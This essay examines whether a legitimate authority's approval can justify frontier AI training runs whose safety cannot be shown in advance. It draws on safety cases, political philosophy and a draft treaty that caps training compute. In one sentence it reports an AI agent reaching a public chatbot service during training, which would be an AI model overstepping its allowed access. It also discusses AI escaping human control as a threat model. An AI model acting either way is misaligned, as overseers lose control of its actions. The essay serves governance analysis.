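# Approving High-Risk AI Development When Its Safety Cannot Be Established in Advance

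## The decision that needs approval, and what is uncertain about it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable yet built. A few companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each new model starts with a training run, the long computation that produces a model or develops it further. Researchers worry that such models could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that people could lose control of the models themselves. No developer can yet show, before a run begins, that the resulting model will be safe in all these respects. The question is whether somebody's approval can justify going ahead anyway and, if so, whose approval and on what terms.

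Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind at the end of 2026. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, it wanted time to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had caused the delay. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

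By its own account, Anthropic had not finished its preparations, and only Anthropic had to be satisfied before it could start. Outside evaluators had begun working inside the company, but the company still made the decision. Nobody had asked the people who would suffer if its judgment turned out wrong. Anthropic was also taking extra care, and a less careful developer could have started in November.

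### Four points at which somebody could say no

Permission could attach to any of four stages, and what an authority would know differs a good deal between them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, largely by predicting what comes next. Before training starts, the developer knows how much computation it will use, on what data, and behind what security, but not what the model will be able to do. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and OpenAI has proposed using it, together with other tests, as a basis for industry-wide capability limits. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hardly comparable between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*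 (2026). A regulator who knew a planned model's expected perplexity would still know rather little about its danger. The argument for asking permission this early is that the capability does not exist yet, whereas at every later stage there is already a model that someone could steal or misuse.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Evaluators now have a model to test, but they cannot tell which habits the rewards will teach it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes alignment as less certain during training and says it therefore relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. InfoCom reports that one OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, one of several incidents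 that the press has linked to a pause in the company's frontier training. Because harm of this sort can happen before anyone has considered releasing the model, OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before any frontier run of this type continues.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for real work. Evaluators can test a more or less finished system, but they know much less about what will happen when the company uses it to build its successor, since each generation could then speed up development of the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may do such work. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

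The evidence is best for the decision to release a model publicly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). But nobody yet knows what a very large number of strangers will try to do with the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026, when the US government placed them under export controls. But nobody can recall weights that a developer has published for download.

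As this sequence proceeds, the authority gains evidence but has less chance to prevent harm. If it decides early, it must do so without much of the relevant evidence, but waiting partly defeats the purpose of requiring its permission.

### Why nobody can settle the merits beforehand

Some abilities appear over a fairly short stretch of training. An older forum post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This emerged fully within a fivefold increase in computation, and the post argues that some other change in the risks could arrive within a threefold increase or less. The example shows that a test that finds no danger in the previous model is weak evidence about the next, though it does not show that dangerous abilities arrive this way, since in-context learning is harmless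 in itself. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which attributes the difficulty of matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

A model that nobody has trained yet also has no track record. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative safety target, under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Showing from experience that a system meets this target would take far too long. If such events occur at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one in ten million with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which requires T to be about 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million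 years of operation without such an event. Running thousands of copies side by side does not help much, because the copies share the same flaws. Any claim to meet such a target must therefore rest on an argument about how the system and its safeguards work.

Experts also disagree about what the threat is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far enough beyond what people can understand. Good evidence of alignment would be enough if misalignment were the whole problem, but if Altman and Brockman are right, an authority must also consider how capable the model will be, however strong that evidence is. Some of Amodei's critics go further and want no such systems at all. Representative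 Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, says that the United States "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

The decision therefore involves uncertainty rather than risk, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Risk* is a gamble with known odds, like roulette, or like fire insurance, where the insurer has records of thousands of similar houses. *Uncertainty* means that nobody knows the odds. Under risk, an authority can multiply the probability of a harm by its size and compare the result with the benefits, but under uncertainty the result mostly reflects whom the authority chose to believe. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten million. Their average is about one in two hundred, half the first adviser's estimate, and it would be almost the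 same if the second adviser had said one in a billion.

Amodei rightly objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. But the odds are still unknown, and approval is harder to give because an authority cannot know how much risk it is approving unless it also settles how the developer will carry out the run.

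### What the words mean

A *safety case* sets out, step by step, why the available evidence shows that a system is safe enough under particular conditions. Buhl and colleagues break it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to the decision-maker. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Safety cases usually concern deployment, but Buhl and colleagues think they could also inform whether to begin a training run, though they add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more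 dangerous future systems.

A *licence* is a permission that a developer must hold before it starts. It carries conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. Under a *stop power*, the developer needs no permission to begin, but an authority can order it to halt. If the authority does nothing, a developer that needs a licence cannot start, while one subject only to a stop power can.

A *legitimate authority* is a body with the right to make a decision for the people it affects, whether or not the decision proves correct. A *justified decision* is one with adequate reasons, given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. People often confuse the two, but a decision can be justified without coming from a legitimate authority, and vice versa.

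| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | A licensing body that a parliament created reads the safety case, hears the objectors and permits a run with sound containment. | The same body permits a run without opening the test report, which shows that the containment leaks. |
| **Illegitimate** | A company's directors hold equally good evidence and start the run, although nobody gave them the right to decide for the people exposed. | The directors start the run with neither good evidence nor any such right. |

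The bottom row is based on the assumption that exposing other people to a serious danger requires some mandate from them. A company could reply that the law lets it train what it likes, and that this is mandate enough. The table cannot settle that dispute. It also has no column for outcomes, because a careful approval can end in disaster and a reckless one is still unjustified if the model happens to be harmless.

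Discussion of the June 2026 export controls shows how easily "legitimate" can be used to mean "justified". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, grants that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model "may have been legitimate". It seems to mean that there may have been good reason for the action. Its complaint is that the president took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In the table's terms, the decision had possibly adequate reasons but doubtful legitimacy.

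### The position in late 2026

The companies set their own conditions. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, but training is part of the research stage, so a run can begin before either review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the capability level it calls Critical, and the company's leaders may reject its safety group's advice. Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of training and internal use. It appears that no frontier training run in the United States or the European Union has needed government approval before it started. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI development or release (in section 3(c), according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI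 Oversight*, 2026). Bills in Congress that would require audits or create powers of suspension had not become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules. Kodama and Chen list duties under California's law and the EU code to assess, secure, publish and report, but none to get permission to train. It is less clear whether release requires government approval. The Center for American Progress contends that the White House now approves new models one by one, under a framework that was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Adam Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two sources are not independent. None of this covers China, where the answer could be different.

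People who accept most of these facts still give four different answers. Those who would rely on legitimate authority hold that a developer may proceed without proof of safety once a body with the right to decide for the people exposed has weighed the matter and approved. Those who insist on evidence reply that approval does not make a dangerous system safer, and that a developer who cannot make the safety argument should not start. Supporters of licensing want a public body to approve each advanced project in advance and set conditions on it. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill described in The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, takes this approach. Supporters of inspection and stop powers would let runs begin without permission and have public authorities step in when they find danger. A draft bill from Anthropic has roughly this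 design but would leave the order to suspend a model to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

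## The case for relying on a legitimate authority

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on how to control AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and resigned after losing confidence in how the company would make its most dangerous decisions. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) proposes rules for making such decisions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things a human can.) He calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that one of the options carries some risk of disaster. His first principle for high-risk decisions is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow.

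Saunders distrusts private judgement, including his own. Someone who simply picks the action that seems best for the world may be wrong about the world, or may have been swayed by colleagues and interests. Saunders therefore wants rules that still work when the person following them is mistaken. At the very least, he wants someone without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He would not leave it to people with vast money or power at stake. He also would not leave it to those who have spent years building the system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it might fail.

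Saunders's example is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. He says that Congress mostly knew nothing of its existence or purpose. The backing of an elected president gave the project some legitimate authority, though narrower than it might have been. Saunders argues that any serious doubt about whether Congress would approve was a reason to tell Congress. He allows some secrecy, provided that those who cite the danger of leaks can point to a specific threat based on active intelligence. Decision-makers can also ask people about hypothetical situations in advance without revealing what is going on. Ideally, Saunders would also consult the public and people in other countries.

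The bomb's later history is a problem for anyone who trusts government approval. Leo Szilárd, a physicist who had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of the weapon, later joined other scientists in petitioning President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using it. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and the project's director responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. So even though an elected government controlled the bomb, the president did not hear an objection from people who understood it.

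Saunders began to think about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he could not imagine wanting to release a system at the Critical level of risk. OpenAI then committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, but the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had, and outsiders had no clear part in the decision. Saunders also faulted Anthropic under his first principle for successfully lobbying to remove the Frontier Model Division from a 2024 California bill. The division would have been much weaker than a licensing body, since it was a state office meant to advise the Attorney General and had no power to impose fines. Anthropic argued that the division's mandate was vague and that it might harm smaller developers.

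One commenter on the essay feared that broad authority is often confused, because a large audience can hold a decision-maker only to the crudest values its members share. The commenter thought a small group of trusted auditors, working in public view, might do better. Another would have put more weight on transparency than on authority. The author replied that the principle was indeed under-defined and perhaps too idealistic, but he still thought developers should try to be accountable to more people. He does not treat authority as sufficient, since his second principle also demands overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

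### The argument and its premises

Saunders's rule is practical advice. To show that approval can *justify* a training run takes a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody has to decide whether the run goes ahead before anyone knows how it will turn out.
2. A private developer has no right to make that decision alone for everyone whom the run exposes to harm.
3. When a fair and accountable procedure makes the decision, those people have reason to accept the result, even if they think it mistaken.
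4. So the approval of a legitimate authority can justify a run whose merits are still open.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, because postponing a run is also a decision. But that does not mean anyone must decide now. Anthropic moved its start date from November to January, and people who insist that a decision cannot wait often have a stake in the answer. The premise also does not distinguish between two reasons the merits may be unsettled. People may not know the facts, such as whether the containment will hold, or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how much danger to accept for benefits such as faster medical research.

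A public decision helps more with the disagreement about values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses how to choose the norms that an AI system should follow. Showing that certain norms were correct would be enough to justify them. Since nobody can show this, supporters of democratic methods hope to justify the norms politically, on the grounds that the people affected had a say. The same reasoning applies fairly well to how much danger to accept, but not to whether the containment will hold, because a vote cannot change that.

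Developers will mostly contest premise 2 by arguing that a legislature made the law that lets them train what they like. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024), which is about automated decisions in areas such as bail and credit, supports much of this argument. It assumes that a power already granted by legitimate law, like an employer's power to dismiss staff, needs no further approval. But it also argues that when technology changes what one party can do to another, a new relation of power arises and needs its own justification. On that view, the general freedom to write software hardly includes a right to endanger millions of people. Developers would have a better case if a legislature had debated dangerous training runs and deliberately left them to the companies. President Trump's order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, but Congress did not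 pass it, and a government that declines to require a permit has not judged any particular run acceptable.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives an example of private firms deciding for everybody. During the Covid-19 pandemic, contact-tracing phone apps had to work with a protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar objects that the public health authorities of liberal democracies should have weighed privacy against health, whether or not the companies did so correctly.

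A company does not gain legitimate authority by setting up a good committee. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about content, and Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedure often impeccable. Yet he thinks the Board lacks authority to govern because it exists by Facebook's decision. The outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in are in a similar position. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, similarly argues that no democratic body has authority over the written principles that guide AI models, and that a company does not acquire such authority by drafting them seriously.

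Without limits, though, premise 2 would also count against driving and running a factory. Both expose strangers to danger without asking each of them, yet both are usually acceptable, partly because public law limits how people may do them. The premise is therefore most plausible for serious dangers on which no public body has set any limit, which describes frontier training fairly well.

Premise 3 needs the most revision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished *pure procedural justice* from *imperfect procedural justice*. Gambling under fair rules is pure procedural justice, because there is no independent standard for the right outcome and any outcome is fair. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a flawless trial can convict an innocent person. Approving a training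 run is much more like the trial. An authority may have some freedom to set the acceptable level of danger, but it can be wrong about whether a run exceeds that level.

When a decision can be right or wrong, fairness alone gives people little reason to accept the result. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks why a society should vote rather than toss a coin if only fairness matters. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence over the outcome, because nobody has any, and it is far cheaper than an election. Hardly anyone would accept being governed that way, and Estlund infers that people also expect a procedure to have some tendency to get things right.

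Estlund uses the jury trial as his model. After a properly conducted trial, a jailer has a duty not to free a convict, and someone seeking private revenge has a duty to leave an acquitted person alone. Within limits, both duties hold even when the verdict is wrong. Evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation give the verdict this authority because they make trials better than chance at identifying the guilty. Estlund calls the general theory *epistemic proceduralism*. It holds that a decision is binding because of the procedure that produced it, and that the procedure can make decisions binding partly because it tends to produce correct ones.

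Premise 3 must therefore require the procedure to be competent as well as fair and accountable. Suppose a commission gives every citizen a hearing and can be voted out, but none of its members can follow a safety case. Its approval of a training run would have about as much force as a flip of Estlund's coin. Supporters of legitimate authority therefore cannot leave technical capacity until after the democratic procedures are in place.

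### What approval might do

Even with the premises repaired, the conclusion is ambiguous because "justify" can mean several things. Approval could make it permissible to start a run, oblige objectors to comply, excuse the decision-makers if the run goes wrong, or make a correct decision more likely. It can do some of these without the others.

On permissibility, Lazar thinks that fully justifying power requires good answers about what it is used for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. *Substantive justification* requires good ends. *Procedural legitimacy* requires consistency, reasons that people can understand, and a chance to contest the decision. *Proper authority* requires that the right people decide, and he thinks the community subject to the power must authorise them through democratic procedures. He allows an exception for grave and urgent emergencies, when unaccountable power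 may be the only way to achieve something important enough to override the objections to it. Developers who say that a rival is about to develop the technology first are in effect claiming this exception. Lazar thinks that such emergencies should be rare, and the claim fails if there is time to obtain approval without undue burden.

On this account, approval is necessary for a run to be permissible, but it is not sufficient. If the run's purpose does not justify its danger, the run is impermissible even if the right people approved it through the right procedure. Unlike the fair gamble, this is not a matter of pure procedural justice, so following the right procedure does not by itself make the result permissible.

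Several theories address whether people who object to a decision must comply with it. Compliance would require a developer whose application fails not to start, and a citizen who thinks an approved run is reckless not to sabotage it. Estlund calls the power to create such duties by command *authority*. Because most people have never consented to their government, he bases authority on what he calls *normative consent* rather than actual consent. If it would have been wrong for a person to refuse consent to an arrangement, her refusal has no force, and she is bound as if she had agreed.

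But Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, finds this idea plausible for authority and does not extend it to "coercion or other invasive actions". Even if it is wrong for someone to refuse to be bound by a public body's decisions, it does not follow that others may treat her as having agreed to be put in danger. A person could thus have a duty not to obstruct an approved run and still have a complaint against those who carry it out. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that normative consent can establish political authority at all. It also argues that, even if normative consent could do so, it would bind people to whichever procedure best finds the right answer, and that real democracies are no better at this than a coin flip.

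The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a different ground for compliance. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his *service conception*, on which an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people to act on reasons they already have. Every developer already has reason not to cause a catastrophe. If a commission judges the danger better than developers do, a developer will act on that reason more successfully by obeying the commission than by trusting its own optimism. People must be able to assess the commission's record, though they need not understand its reasoning. No commission in the United States or Europe has a record of approving frontier training runs, so for now Raz's theory can support a new authority only provisionally.

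On Rost's summary, the democratic theorist Thomas Christiano grounds authority in public equality rather than in a record of that sort. Institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. An objector who could speak, vote and hear an answer has received the same standing as everyone else, and if she then obstructs the run, she puts her own judgement above that of her equals. She therefore has a reason to comply even if the commission is only moderately good at its job. Secret approval would have almost no authority on this view, because people cannot recognise equal treatment in a hearing they did not know about.

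None of these philosophers is chiefly concerned with blame. Whether a decision-maker deserves blame depends on the evidence they had at the time or could have found with a reasonable search. Saunders applies this standard to Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. Some scientists on the project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. He could imagine accepting the test because, as he understands it, calculations had ruled that outcome out beyond reasonable doubt. He would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a one in a thousand chance of it would probably have been too high.

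A reader objected that the calculations were good but did not settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt, and that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking them until the day of the test. The continued checking does not prove that they seriously doubted the calculations, since it is sensible to recheck even a tiny chance of so large a loss. But if the reader is right about the evidence, Saunders ought to think worse of the decision, even though the atmosphere did not catch fire.

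If an authority permits a run with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the outcome is a poor guide to whether it decided well, because the decision will look wise 999 times out of 1,000 even if it was unjustified. The standard also has to cover a series of decisions, since Saunders expects companies to face a number of these choices as the technology improves. A hundred independent runs, each with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. An authority that judged each run separately could find every one tolerable and still approve a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

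A developer can fairly place some of the blame on the body that approved its training run only if it disclosed everything, including bad test results, and kept to the conditions. Even then, it has a weaker excuse than Estlund's jailer, because the jailer has a duty to hold the prisoner, whereas a permit allows a training run without requiring it. If the company's own engineers still think the run is too dangerous, the company can call it off, so it cannot claim that the commission made it go ahead.

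Supporters of majority decision often invoke Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that it makes a correct decision more likely. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. With nine commissioners who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 27 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum say that real cases almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Independence would be a particular problem for this commission, because nine people who all rely on the developer's test report may all make the same mistake, and then the majority does no better than one of them. Estlund also thinks that the theorem fails for democracy, and he places more modest hopes in discussion. The commission is more likely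 to improve the decision because outsiders do not share the bias of people in the company, who all have something to lose if the run stops. Saunders asks for this freedom from bias as a minimum.

### Irreversible harm, ignorance and expertise

Opponents can accept that a legitimate body's mistaken decisions can be binding and still deny that this holds when the mistake causes an irreversible catastrophe. Estlund's own example of a binding mistake is a mild one, in which a properly functioning democracy charges him more tax than is just but leaves him enough for a decent life. He says that authority must have limits but does not try to locate them. Taxpayers can also campaign to repeal a bad tax, and a court can free a wrongly convicted prisoner. An authority is accountable partly because people can punish and correct it afterwards, and nobody could do so after human extinction, the outcome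 that people most fear.

Governments make irreversible decisions, such as sending soldiers to war, and few people think a government could never have the right to do so. Refusing permission can also lead to deaths, if a delayed model would have helped to find a treatment. Irreversibility therefore does not by itself put a decision beyond all authority, but an ordinary majority or a single regulator may still not have enough authority to make it. If a decision cannot be corrected afterwards, it seems reasonable to require wider agreement, a longer hearing for objectors and a smaller permitted risk beforehand. None of the theories quantifies these requirements.

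Another objection is that approval given in ignorance is invalid. Stone and Mittelstadt explain that consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary. They find that consent to automated systems often fails on both counts, since people may not know how a system works or may have no real alternative to it. The problem looks worse for frontier training, because the developers themselves do not know what the model will be able to do. But if valid approval required knowing the odds, nobody could validly approve a training run.

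An authority can make an informed decision about a training run without knowing how it will turn out. Similarly, a patient can consent to an experimental drug if her doctor tells her that its long-term effects are unknown, but her consent would be void if the doctor had withheld a worrying result. The authority therefore needs all the relevant evidence that the developer has, along with a frank account of what nobody knows. The comparison with medicine ends there, because a patient can refuse for herself, while a person exposed to a training run can at most hope that the authority refuses for everyone. This means the authority's decision cannot rest on individual consent, however well informed the authority is.

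Critics from the opposite side ask why a public body should decide at all when experts know more. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to rule the *expert/boss fallacy*, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's agreement. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You would manage your friend's money better, but that does not entitle you to manage it.

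Estlund holds that a claim to expertise can justify political authority only if it is generally acceptable, meaning acceptable from every point of view except those that are, for instance, crazy or vicious. The economist Bryan Caplan was unpersuaded. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound exchange with Estlund, he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He suspected that Estlund's position comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The worry has some force, because much depends on who decides which points of view to exclude.

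For frontier AI, however, Caplan's "if true" is hard to establish. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both have excellent claims to expertise, but they disagree about whether a well-aligned system could still escape human control. Under a rule that the best-informed person should decide, someone would first have to judge which of them that is. An authority should take expert advice on whether containment works, but the experts' knowledge does not determine how much danger other people ought to bear.

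### Two identical training runs

Perhaps the most basic objection is that legitimacy and justification are different things, so neither can be inferred from the other. Stone and Mittelstadt draw here on the philosopher A. John Simmons, whose best-known paper on the subject is *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). Their example is apartheid South Africa, a plainly illegitimate regime that had laws against murder. Preventing murder was reason enough for the state to enforce those laws, but enforcing them did not give the regime a right to rule.

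Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate what approval might add when it does not change the risk. They plan the same training run, with the same data, computing power, containment, test results and unknown chance of disaster. Alder gives its whole file to a competent commission that a parliament has created. The commission hears objectors, publishes its reasons and approves the run without adding conditions. Birch's directors study an identical file just as carefully and vote to start, which no law forbids.

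Alder's permit makes nobody safer, because the two runs are the same. In practice the commission would probably have demanded changes, which would be a good argument for having it, but an argument about safety. With safety held equal, one difference is what would have happened if the file had been worse. The commission could have stopped Alder, but only Birch's directors could have stopped Birch, and they stood to profit from the run. The people exposed to Birch's run depended on the directors' restraint, even though the directors read the evidence properly this time. Lazar argues more generally that people subject to power without procedural limits are not fully free, even when its holder happens to use it well.

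The companies can also give different answers to someone who objected. Alder can tell her that a body in which she had an equal say heard her argument, answered it and decided against her, whereas Birch can tell her only that its directors were right. They may be right, but that gives her no reason to accept that the decision was theirs to make, just as understanding your friend's finances better than he does doesn't give you the right to make his financial decisions. If she broke into Alder's data centre to stop the run, she would be acting rather like the vigilante who overrules a jury. If she broke into Birch's, she would not be overruling any such verdict, although the ordinary law against breaking in would still bind her.

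If the file instead contained a test result showing that the containment leaks, both runs would be unjustified, and Alder's permit would only mean that the commission was also at fault. If the file were unchanged and both runs ended in the same unforeseeable disaster, the disaster would not make either decision unjustified. But Birch's victims would have a grievance that Alder's would not, because the directors took the gamble on their behalf without any right to do so.

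Someone who thinks only harm matters would say that the two runs do not differ in any important way. No further fact about the models or the danger can answer this objection, because both are identical by design. Those who rely on legitimate authority must argue that risking people's lives without the right to do so wrongs them even when no one is harmed.

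## The case that approval cannot replace evidence of safety

Alder's permit changed who made the decision but not how dangerous the project was. People who insist on evidence therefore think a permit is not enough. In their view, nobody, not even a parliament, may risk everyone's lives before someone has shown that the project is safe.

The best-known version of the demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that is substantially better than people at every mental task. The signatories want to prohibit its development until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of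 the public signed the letter, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

### Consensus and buy-in

The prohibition would stay in place if only one condition were met. Voters might back a project that most researchers think is reckless, or researchers might agree that a method works while voters still reject it because they do not want machines to surpass them.

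Approval by a legitimate authority is relevant only to public buy-in, and does not guarantee it. A regulator can grant a permit that most citizens oppose, and a parliament can pass a law by one vote. A government also represents only its own citizens, while a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere.

Scientific consensus does not establish safety either, since scientists can agree and be wrong. It is probably the best evidence an outsider can check, but the Statement leaves open how many dissenters a "broad" consensus can include and whether the developers' own researchers should count. There was certainly no such consensus in 2023. In a survey from that year, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform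 people at all tasks. The survey is old and measures opinion, so it provides little evidence of how large the danger is.

Developers accept part of the principle. A September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, collects their earlier promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development" if its technology outran its ability to operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour them, which is harder to maintain now that Anthropic has postponed a training run. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two sides therefore differ mainly over who must be convinced, since Amodei's rule lets a developer continue until it loses confidence in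 itself, while the Statement bars it from starting until outsiders have confidence in it.

Some critics think that approval without good evidence is worse than no approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody can reliably determine what a model might later do. They fear, as Common Dreams reports, that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the public would learn little from a permit except that somebody had looked at the model. But if nobody can assess a single model, developers also cannot meet these critics' own demand for evidence one model at a time, which pushes the critics towards a general halt.

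### A draft treaty and a bill

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that ability before a model exists, so the draft mostly limits how much computation a developer uses. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

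| Training computation | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only training methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the prohibited amount of compute, and neither was the most capable model even then. The treaty would therefore stop a great deal of training that nobody expects to produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal. They also reject carrying on for now and pausing later, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to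 police its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes much more intrusive measures. For the same reason, the draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and real training runs are slower. But a developer could secretly use them to pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the chip rule protects the upper limit far better than the lower one.

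The most contentious part of the treaty is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise make a limit on computing power less and less effective. The treaty would still allow work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, and the use of existing models.

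They leave the terms for lifting the ban open to negotiation. Their suggestions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving the problems it sets out to solve, and an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions make the Statement's demand for scientific consensus fairly specific. But they do not include public buy-in, and the treaty's governing council would at first consist of two governments, one of which does not answer to voters.

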